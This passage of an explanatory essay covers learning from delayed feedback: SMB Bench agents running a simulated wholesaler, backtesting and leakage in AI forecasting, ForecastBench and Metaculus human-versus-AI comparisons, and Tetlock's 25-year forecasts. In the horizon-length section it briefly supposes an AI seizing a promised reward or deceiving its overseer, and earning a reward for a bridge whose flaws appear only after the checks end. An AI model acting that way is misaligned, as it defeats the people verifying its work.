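independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 loans are worth about 99, and the margin of error grows from half a point to nearly five points.

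A batch also can't replace lessons that depend on earlier results. If the bank uses its results to design a new kind of loan, it has to wait another year to find out how that loan performs. Where suitable records exist, a developer can avoid part of the wait by training a system on past events.

### Results about a system that has been replaced

The second harm comes from change during the wait. Awad and Sengar compared delay with how fast the data shifts. With AI, the system itself can change faster than anyone can measure its effects.

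*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models. They worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

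The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and participants got Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced the ones participants had used for most of the trial.

The trial took only eight of the 34 weeks between its first session and publication. Analysis, writing and other work took the rest, and more staff might have shortened that part. Even then, newer models would have superseded some of those in the trial before it ended, since two came out while it was running.

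Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes. The result is uncertain even for the models of 2025. The researchers designed the trial assuming completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A repeat trial could reuse the tasks and scoring rules, but it would need new participants, and its models could be out of date by the time its results came out.

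The same problem arises when a developer trains on late results. Suppose a company releases a new version of an adviser every four months, and it takes a year to learn whether its advice was right. Each result concerns a version three releases old. Training on it may correct a mistake the current version no longer makes, and can't reveal mistakes introduced since.

### Tracing a result to its cause

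Credit assignment means working out which earlier decision caused a later result. A restaurant might halve its vegetable orders from a wholesaler in week six. The wholesaler may have delivered too little in week three, another wholesaler may have cut its prices, or the restaurant may have fewer diners.

Working out which decision caused an outcome is a separate problem from waiting for the outcome. A chess game may take only an hour, but the loser may not know which of forty moves was the mistake. A forecast for 2056 takes thirty years to resolve, but it is one answer with one outcome, so there are no other decisions to separate it from. The two problems often occur together because a long wait leaves time for more decisions and more outside events.

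Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many attempts a learner needs when it sees only one total score at the end. They give an algorithm that needs at most about

$$\frac{C H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps in each attempt, $\varepsilon$ is how close to the best strategy the learner must get, and $C$ describes how hard the environment is to explore. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this bound by eight. In well-structured problems, a score at the end can teach a learner about as efficiently as a score for every step.

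Other problems become far harder when the learner receives only the total reward. Chen and colleagues construct a task with only two steps whose reward depends on $d$ unknown quantities. A learner that receives a reward after each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. With only the total, the number of attempts grows exponentially with $d$, and no algorithm can avoid this. A long delay also makes each attempt take longer. Scoring the individual steps, known as process supervision, can help if someone can judge them correctly.

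### How AI agents handle delayed effects

SMB Bench, a recent test, measures credit assignment in a business where the effects of a decision can take weeks to appear. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put a language model in charge of buying produce for a wholesaler over ninety simulated days. The simulation doesn't run in real time, so the test separates the difficulty of tracing effects to their causes from the wait for those effects.

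The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, with only the business records and its own notebook to tell it what happened before. It checks sales, compares suppliers' prices, places orders and updates its notes. It can also turn on protection for a customer, which means the wholesaler buys any missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

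Several effects of these decisions are easy to miss. The wholesaler records no sales when a shelf is empty, so demand looks lower than it was. Emergency purchases save today's delivery but use up cash that the wholesaler needs for later orders. In some versions of the test, customers who receive too little gradually order less. If a customer's deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that customer's orders.

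The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each in three versions. In the first version, a normal quarter, customers don't react to short deliveries. In the second, they do. In the third, they also do, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21. A model can't tell the versions apart on the first morning. Sixteen models attempted every task three times, which gave 859 valid runs.

The main point of comparison was a fixed buying rule that takes no notes and never adapts. It estimates demand from the past fourteen days, corrects for hours when the shelf was empty, and orders from the cheapest supplier with a small safety margin. Only three models earned more on average:

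| Buyer | Average profit, all tasks | Normal quarters | Changed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

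None of the sixteen models beat the rule in every run, and all of them earned less than a scripted expert buyer, which made $10,795. A program with perfect knowledge of the future made $16,923. Claude Opus 5.5 was only $650 behind the rule in normal quarters but nearly $8,000 behind when customers or suppliers changed.

Profit depends on more than credit assignment, though. The nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined in detail all bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule, and runs that bought less generally earned less. The rule avoids many short deliveries by keeping enough stock, which doesn't require learning how short deliveries affect customers.

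The notebooks give more direct evidence. Those nine models ran 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote down that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. In only 12 (3.7%), the model wrote this down and then protected all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 noted the link in 26 runs but never acted on it in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall in orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not turn on protection until day 71.

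The 3.7% figure understates how well the models did, because some had no need to change course. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was already protecting every customer and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 94% of customers' product orders. A fairer measure is the share of runs in which the model acted promptly after identifying the cause, which was 12 of 69, or 17%. Notebooks are also an incomplete record of why a model acted.

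In other decisions, too, the models often failed to act on their own conclusions. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After weeks with long stockouts, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes calling for more stock but raised their orders in only eight cases. When Bansal and colleagues replayed these episodes with the extra orders placed, the wholesaler's net value for the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

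In one successful run, Gemini 4 Argon found the cause by comparing customers. It protected two of them on day 2. By day 10, their orders had held steady while those of the four unprotected customers had roughly halved, so the model protected the other four that morning. In another run, Grok 4.7 saw no sign after eight days that short deliveries reduced orders, and it left protection off. The damage took weeks to build up, so Grok 4.7 had judged the outcome too early.

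### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach these skills to a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Two early experiments had failed. In one, rewarding single purchases raised the score for each purchase but lowered profit over the quarter, because products share trucks, storage and cash. In the other, they trained an older Qwen model to copy 65,235 actions from the best runs of the leading models, but 17 of 24 test runs ended early with errors, and none beat the run it was compared with.

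The better method restarted old runs partway through. The simulator restored a leading model's business as it stood on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the Qwen model played four continuations to the end of the quarter. A continuation scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. All four shared the same history and the same future chance events, so any difference between them came from decisions after the restart. This made credit assignment easier. Restarting late in the quarter also shortened the wait for a result from 90 simulated days to between 5 and 30.

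After 64 such continuations, the researchers had the trained and untrained models each run a business that neither had seen for twelve quarters, with identical instructions. The trained model withdrew customer protection an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter instead of three. Its ability to recognise that empty shelves hide demand hardly changed, rising from 84.7% to 85.6%. Training therefore seems to have improved how consistently the model acted on what it knew more than it improved what the model noticed.

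The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but this $1,489 improvement has a standard error of $1,133, so the result is compatible with no improvement in profit. GPT-6 Astra made a profit of $1,969 on the same business. The trained model protected its customers but kept too little stock, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending occurred while it had affordable wholesale offers available.

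People also did much of the learning. Bansal and colleagues studied the records of four training businesses and wrote rules into the model's instructions, including one to protect every customer from the first day. On the business they used for development, better instructions raised the average result from a loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly by preventing failed runs that counted as large losses. Training then raised it to $2,419. The researchers leave open whether an agent could find such rules without human help. Their results also come from one kind of simulated business, and they selected its delayed effects for being large enough to matter.

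### How people learn from late results

People have similar trouble with delays. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) studied people who managed a simulated inventory. *Emotionally-Informed Decisions* (2021) cites the experiment as evidence that delayed feedback leads to worse decisions. A common mistake in such tasks is to forget actions that have not yet taken effect. For example, a manager who needs 100 more units when delivery takes four weeks might order 100 every week until the first delivery arrives, by which time 400 units are on the way or in the warehouse.

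Longer delays don't always cause measurable harm. An earlier experiment, Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), varied how strongly and how late people's actions fed back into the system. Stronger feedback made people perform worse, but the experiment did not show an effect of delay length.

Delay can also change which strategies people choose. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, had people run a simulated service firm. An earlier account of the work, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, reports that longer delays pushed people towards strategies with quick returns, even when those were far from the best. Random noise in the results was harmful only when delays were short.

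Experience doesn't reliably make up for delayed feedback. Managers in Rahmandad and Gary's experiments trusted their existing beliefs more than other participants did, and they performed worse when the task didn't fit those beliefs. In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017), experienced managers did no better than novices in a simulation where security investments took time to pay off. In the simulated markets of *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people improved on average as they repeated the same task, but complex feedback hurt their performance as much as before.

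Knowing the length of the delay may matter as much as shortening it. *Effects of feedback delay on learning* tested four simulated learners on a simple resource allocation task. All four found the best solution when they judged the delay correctly, but when they misjudged it, they learned much more slowly and in many cases never found the best solution. A wholesaler would make this mistake by expecting customers to react within a week when they take three.

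The psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments helps explain when experience can be trusted. As *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises it, a kind environment gives accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one feedback is missing or biased. Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019) discusses a later paper that separates the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned, and experience is a safer guide when the two match.

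Delay alone doesn't make an environment wicked. A bank that keeps complete records of its one-year loans, for example, gets slow but accurate feedback. Selective feedback is biased even when it is instant. But a long delay makes a mismatch more likely, because the setting has more time to change before anyone can use the lesson.

### The horizon length hypothesis

Some AI researchers once expected the computing power needed to train a model of a given size to grow in proportion to the length of the feedback loop in its task. This is called the horizon length hypothesis. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay by a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, compares balancing a pole on your hand, which has a feedback loop of less than a second, with running a company, which has one of months or years. The second loop is up to 100 million times as long, so the hypothesis implies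 that training an AI to run a company could take up to 100 million times as much computing power.

The idea had some theoretical support. In reinforcement learning, longer tasks give noisier training signals, so a learner needs proportionally more samples. But experiments on how training needs grow had given inconsistent results, and the essay reported that even measuring the feedback loop of a real task was hard.

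The main objection is that a model doesn't have to learn a slow task from scratch. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word in a text, where the answer is available at once. They can then practise on progressively longer tasks, and need relatively little training on the slowest ones. Similarly, much of what a company director learns comes from meetings, negotiations and monthly accounts, not from whether the company eventually succeeds. The essay therefore concludes, with some hesitation, that the hypothesis is a poor guide to the cost of training.

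SMB Bench partly supports this objection. The Qwen model already had general skills, and four rounds of training on short continuations, which cost about $606, changed how it behaved over a full quarter. But it still lost money, so the training did not give it everything the longer task required.

Another reply is that an agent can work towards a reward a year away without having trained on year-long tasks. Suppose someone gives an AI $100,000 and promises a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. After receiving the $1 billion, the person has lawyers and accountants look for fraud or other damage for a year before giving the reward. If the AI is motivated by the reward and can plan, the delay need not stop it from trying. Similarly, people set out to build large companies without first practising on hundreds of others.

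This argument is persuasive about motivation but explains less about learning. The promise of a reward can guide an agent's plans today, but the reward comes too late to teach the agent how to carry them out, so it has to learn those skills from tasks with faster feedback. The arrangement also works only if the AI can't seize the reward or deceive the person who gives it. The extra year catches only the problems that appear within that year, so an AI that built a bridge under the same terms would still earn its reward if the steel began to fail in year ten.

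## Training and testing AI on events that have already happened

Backtesting avoids the wait by asking a system about events that have already happened. The tester chooses a past date, gives the system only material from before that date, asks about something that happened later, and scores the answer immediately. For example, a tester could give a model the news up to 1 March 2026 and ask whether regular petrol in the United States would average more than $4 a gallon in April. The average was $4.10, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report from the forecasting platform Metaculus, so a model that answered 70% would get its Brier score of 0.09 within seconds. Anyone who asked the same question in March had to wait until the end of April.

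The score is meaningful only if the model has no access to the answer. Its training data must end before the event, and any search engine or archive it uses must return nothing from after the chosen date.

### Training on questions with known answers

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used backtesting to train a model as well as to test it. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the data service they used for their training questions, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

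The researchers freeze an archive of English-language news at a chosen date and generate yes-or-no questions from the articles published by then. The model in training, called the predictor, is Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It is given articles from before the date, reasons about the question and outputs a probability. A second model, the resolver, uses later news to determine whether the event happened. The resolver is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It isn't shown the forecasts, so the predictor can't raise its score by sounding persuasive.

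Once the resolver has decided, the predictor receives a reward equal to the log score:

$$R = y \ln p + (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

Here $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen scores −2.3, and a forecast of 99.9% scores −6.9.

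The predictor answers each question four times, and training subtracts the average of the four rewards from each reward, as with the arithmetic problem earlier. Suppose it gives 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, with an average of −0.45. The training signals are about −0.25, −0.06, +0.09 and +0.22, which favours the two higher forecasts. A single question therefore pushes the predictor towards overconfidence. If such events happen only 60% of the time, the other 40% of questions push its forecasts down, and the two effects balance when it answers about 60%.

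The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and outcomes that came between a few days and several weeks later. All the test questions had forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. One test used 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus:

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B before training, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.23 |
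| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen. If events that a model rates at 80% happen 60% of the time, the gap is 0.20. Training halved this error and improved the Brier score by 27%.

The original model scored poorly, since a model that always answers 50% would score 0.25. Much of the gain may come from learning how confident to be. An average gap of 0.22 between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies adds at least about 0.05 (0.22 squared) to a Brier score, and a developer can remove most of that by rescaling the model's probabilities with a simple formula. Turtel and colleagues did not test a rescaled version of the original model, so it's unclear how much better the trained model understands events.

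The improvement seems to carry over to new kinds of question. It was larger on the Metaculus questions than on 500 test questions from the researchers' own generator, where the Brier score improved by 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that the trained model also reached first place on a live sports forecasting leaderboard, but that small open models trained this way had not matched the best closed models of their time.

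### Waiting for the real outcome

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the system collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web at least once and gives a probability. The system stores the searches, the reasoning and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, calculates the reward for each forecast (the negative Brier score) and updates the model.

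This takes a day per round, but the answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet. The model also learns how to search. In *Future-as-Label* the researchers supplied the articles, so training couldn't teach the model what to look for.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days on up to 500 questions a day. They then gave all nine versions of each model, from before training to day eight, the same 500 new questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with each day of training. On a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, all three models did better after training, and on some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

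The models could also look at prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. So some of the improvement could come from getting better at finding and copying these estimates. Han and colleagues leave this for later work.

The training was fast only because each question resolved within a day. If each question had taken a month, eight rounds of training, each using the results of the last, would have taken eight months. A backtest on past month-long questions could run the same eight rounds as fast as the computers allow.

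### How backtests go wrong

A small leak can change the result of a close comparison. The AIA Forecaster, an AI system, had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments (lower scores are better). *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. One forecast usually draws on several results, so the share of affected questions could be higher. If leaks had turned 3% of the system's forecasts from typical to perfect, its average score would have improved by 0.0033, which is more than its lead of 0.003.

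The usual sign of a leak is a drop in performance when the system moves to live questions. The AIA Forecaster's live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its performance from the market's. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Other researchers did not find the same advantage on a different set of questions. Leakage isn't the only possible explanation, since the system beat the crowd only after rescaling its own probabilities and not the crowd's.

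Search engines often cause leaks by giving pages the wrong date. If a publisher updates an article after the event and the search engine still lists it under its original date, a search for pages from before March can return a fact from April. Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but that doesn't catch articles that were edited later and still carry their original date. A tester can look for these leaks by reading the sources behind the most confident correct forecasts, especially those about events that surprised people at the time.

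The model can also have learned the answer in training. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know. Relying on developers' stated knowledge cutoffs doesn't fully prevent the problem either, because these dates are often estimates and later training can add newer facts. Plotting accuracy by event date can help, since a sudden drop suggests when the model's knowledge actually ends.

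Dropping the questions that didn't resolve clearly causes a different error, which is to make events look more likely than they are. Suppose a tester asks about 100 company mergers, and 40 go through by the deadline. Companies announce completed mergers, so the resolver confirms all 40. Of the 60 that don't go through, it finds clear evidence for only 30, because missed deadlines often go unreported. If the tester discards the other 30, 40 of the remaining 70 mergers were completed, or 57%. A model trained on these data would learn to predict 57% when the true figure is 40%.

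Both training studies discarded questions in this way. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence, and in *FutureWorld* about 36% had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Waiting for the real outcome therefore prevents leaks but not the bias from discarding questions, which makes live forecasts too high or too low on average. A tester can measure this bias directly by settling a random sample of the discarded questions by hand.

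### The longest horizon a backtest can reach

A backtest can't test a forecast over a period longer than the time since the model's knowledge ended. If that knowledge ends on date $K$ and the test takes place on date $N$, the longest possible horizon is

$$h_{\max} = N - K$$

Suppose a model's training data ends on 31 January 2026 and a developer tests the model on 30 November 2026. The longest horizon the developer can test is ten months, so one-year questions are impossible. One-month questions can start on any day in a nine-month period, but nine-month questions have to start within a single month. Starting from an earlier date doesn't lengthen the horizon. If the developer asks a question as of January 2025, the training data already covers the following year, so the model is effectively forecasting from January 2026.

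The questions that take longest to resolve also give the least reliable results. All the nine-month questions cover nearly the same nine months, so one war or recession could affect many of them at once, as with the bank's one-year loans.

To test two-year forecasts, the developer would have to keep the same model until the end of January 2028, and newer models would probably have replaced it by then. Testing an older model allows a longer horizon now, but the results are weaker evidence about current systems. A thirty-year test in November 2026 would need a model with no information from after November 1996.

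### How ForecastBench handles the delay

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test in which AI systems submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Each round has 500 questions, half generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

ForecastBench publishes results in two stages. A system enters a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its data questions have resolved, typically after about 10 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The main ranking adds the market questions and takes 50 days. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) explains that a reliable estimate needs about 50 days of predictions. GPT-5, for example, entered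 the round of 31 August 2025, and the institute scheduled its score for 20 October.

The early ranking is useful but covers the kind of question on which AI has the clearest advantage. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, compares relying on the early ranking to grading only the multiple-choice part of an exam. In April 2026, superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions in the main ranking. Even the main ranking is short-term at first, because when a system joins it, no event more than 50 days after the system's first forecasts can have affected its score.

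### Whether AI matches the best human forecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, while the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had earlier projected that AI would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

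The announcement was based on a statistical test of whether each system differed from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is weaker than showing that the systems and the superforecasters are equal. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

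In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cited trials in which teams beat individuals. The AI systems also answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

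Dominus (2026) tested part of this objection in *The Copier Line*. The human score on market questions comes from 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved questions, while some AI systems have answered more than 3,000. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favourable mix of questions and found that correcting for it changed their score by only 0.0006. The comparison therefore seems fair in its mix of questions, but this check doesn't measure how well a team of superforecasters would do today.

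Good Judgment's other objection was that AI systems might be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus measured how much the price helps, using ForecastBench's index:

$$I = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{B})$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it lowered the score on average.

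Copying market prices can't easily explain the top scores, though. On market questions, Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, scored 75.6. Even a system that copied the latest price on the day its forecast was due would have scored only about 72.3.

There is still little evidence that anyone beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, while none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi AI and the superforecasters both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. According to the article, entries were compared with the price forecasters saw, but ForecastBench's scoring uses the price on the due date, which is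 ten days newer and more accurate. The test was therefore harder than the article's wording suggests, and some of the 442 entries may have done no worse than the earlier price.

The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of past US Federal Reserve decisions with the market's. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers, while superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on such decisions.

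Metaculus's tournaments avoid several of these problems. It recruits a new team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records, and they answer the same live questions as the AI systems ("bots"). The Pros can talk to each other and have three days per question, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

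where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

| Season | Bots against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
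| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

These scores compare the Pros with a team of the ten best bots, and individual Pros still tend to outscore individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't close this gap, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

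Good Judgment had pointed to Metaculus's results in July as evidence that people were well ahead, but the two seasons of 2026 no longer support that. Some forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who had doubted AI a year earlier noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further and concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. For questions that resolve within a few months, parity seems the safer reading of the Metaculus results.

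An AI can forecast as well as people and still be wrong, because both can make the same mistake. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Training on past events may make such underestimates worse in a field that is speeding up, since the model learns how quickly things used to change.

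### Questions about choices nobody made

Backtests and live tournaments can only score forecasts about what happened, but people who want advice often need to compare choices. A city might ask how crime would change if it cut its police budget by a tenth. If the city makes the cut, it can't observe what would have happened without it, so waiting will never answer the question directly.

Forecasters can instead ask what will happen if the city makes the cut, and score the answer only if it does. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. Even an accurate answer might not show the cut's effect. A city may cut its police budget because a recession has reduced its tax income, and the recession could also affect crime.

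The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the effect of that decision directly. The results may not carry over to real policies, because a game is much simpler than a city, but they could still show whether a system that makes good ordinary forecasts can also predict the effects of a choice well.

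## Forecasts that take a decade or more to resolve

A good record on short questions is some reason to trust a forecaster on long ones, but it's hard to know how strong. AI systems now match the best people on questions that resolve within months, and no backtest of a current model covers a much longer period. To test whether people who do better on short forecasts also do better on 25-year ones, researchers need records of people who made both kinds a generation ago. Very few such records exist.

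### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected one of them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecasts came due in 2022. In both 1988 and 1997, forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

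The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the subject. There were 15 specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders, and the others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and picked from eleven probabilities between 0 and 100%. The instructions were to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

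In a later reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose a government acts whenever a forecast reaches some threshold, such as 30%. A low threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of false alarms for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area beneath it. This area has a simple meaning. Take one random forecast for an event that happened ($f_1$) and one for an event that didn't ($f_0$). Then

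$$\text{AUC} = P(f_1 > f_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(f_1 = f_0)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a guesser scores 0.5. The measure depends only on the ranking, so someone who gave 2% to every country that went nuclear and 1% to all the others would score 1, although the probabilities were far too low. The Brier score (lower is better) penalises that mistake, so the table shows both.

| Forecasts | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years | Brier score, 25 years |
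|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the group that did better over five years also did better over 25, and its lead grew. Both groups beat a rule that always predicts no change, which would have scored 0.12 over 25 years. On borders, the specialists did no better than the generalists, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. Both groups still beat the no-change rule, which scored 0.23.

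The nuclear result rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period. The specialists' 0.98 over five years depends on eleven forecasts of a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. The main significance test compares the two groups on 126 pairs of scores, but these come from only 42 questions, each scored at three overlapping horizons, so the test probably makes the specialists' lead look more certain than it is.

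The same forecasters also show how little a good record may say about still longer periods. In 1997 they estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better score so far because nobody has used a nuclear weapon since the forecasts were made. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse score. The two groups nearly agree about the risk by 2097, so their scores so far don't help anyone choose between those forecasts.

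### Why the subjects matter

Tetlock and colleagues picked subjects on which long forecasts had a fair chance of success. They wanted between 5% and 25% of cases to change over 25 years, and the actual rates were 12% for the nuclear questions and 23% for the border questions. They acknowledge that this selection favored success, and that the questions were easy ones in a calm period. The study therefore shows that useful 25-year forecasts are possible on at least one subject. It can't show how common such subjects are, and a fast-moving one like AI would not have qualified.

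This also weakens the study's projection to longer horizons. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100. On that curve, the nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always answers 50%, while forecasters of border changes would lose that advantage soon after year 50. But answering 50% is a very poor strategy for rare events, so beating it requires little skill. Extending the curve also means assuming that the next 75 years will be as predictable as the first 25.

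Three political scientists published commentaries on why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Daniel Treisman, as Tetlock and colleagues summarise his argument, proposed that expertise helps most when causes are moderately regular. If they are very regular, generalists can see the pattern too, and if they are very irregular, nobody can. A nuclear weapon requires particular technology and a government that wants it, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

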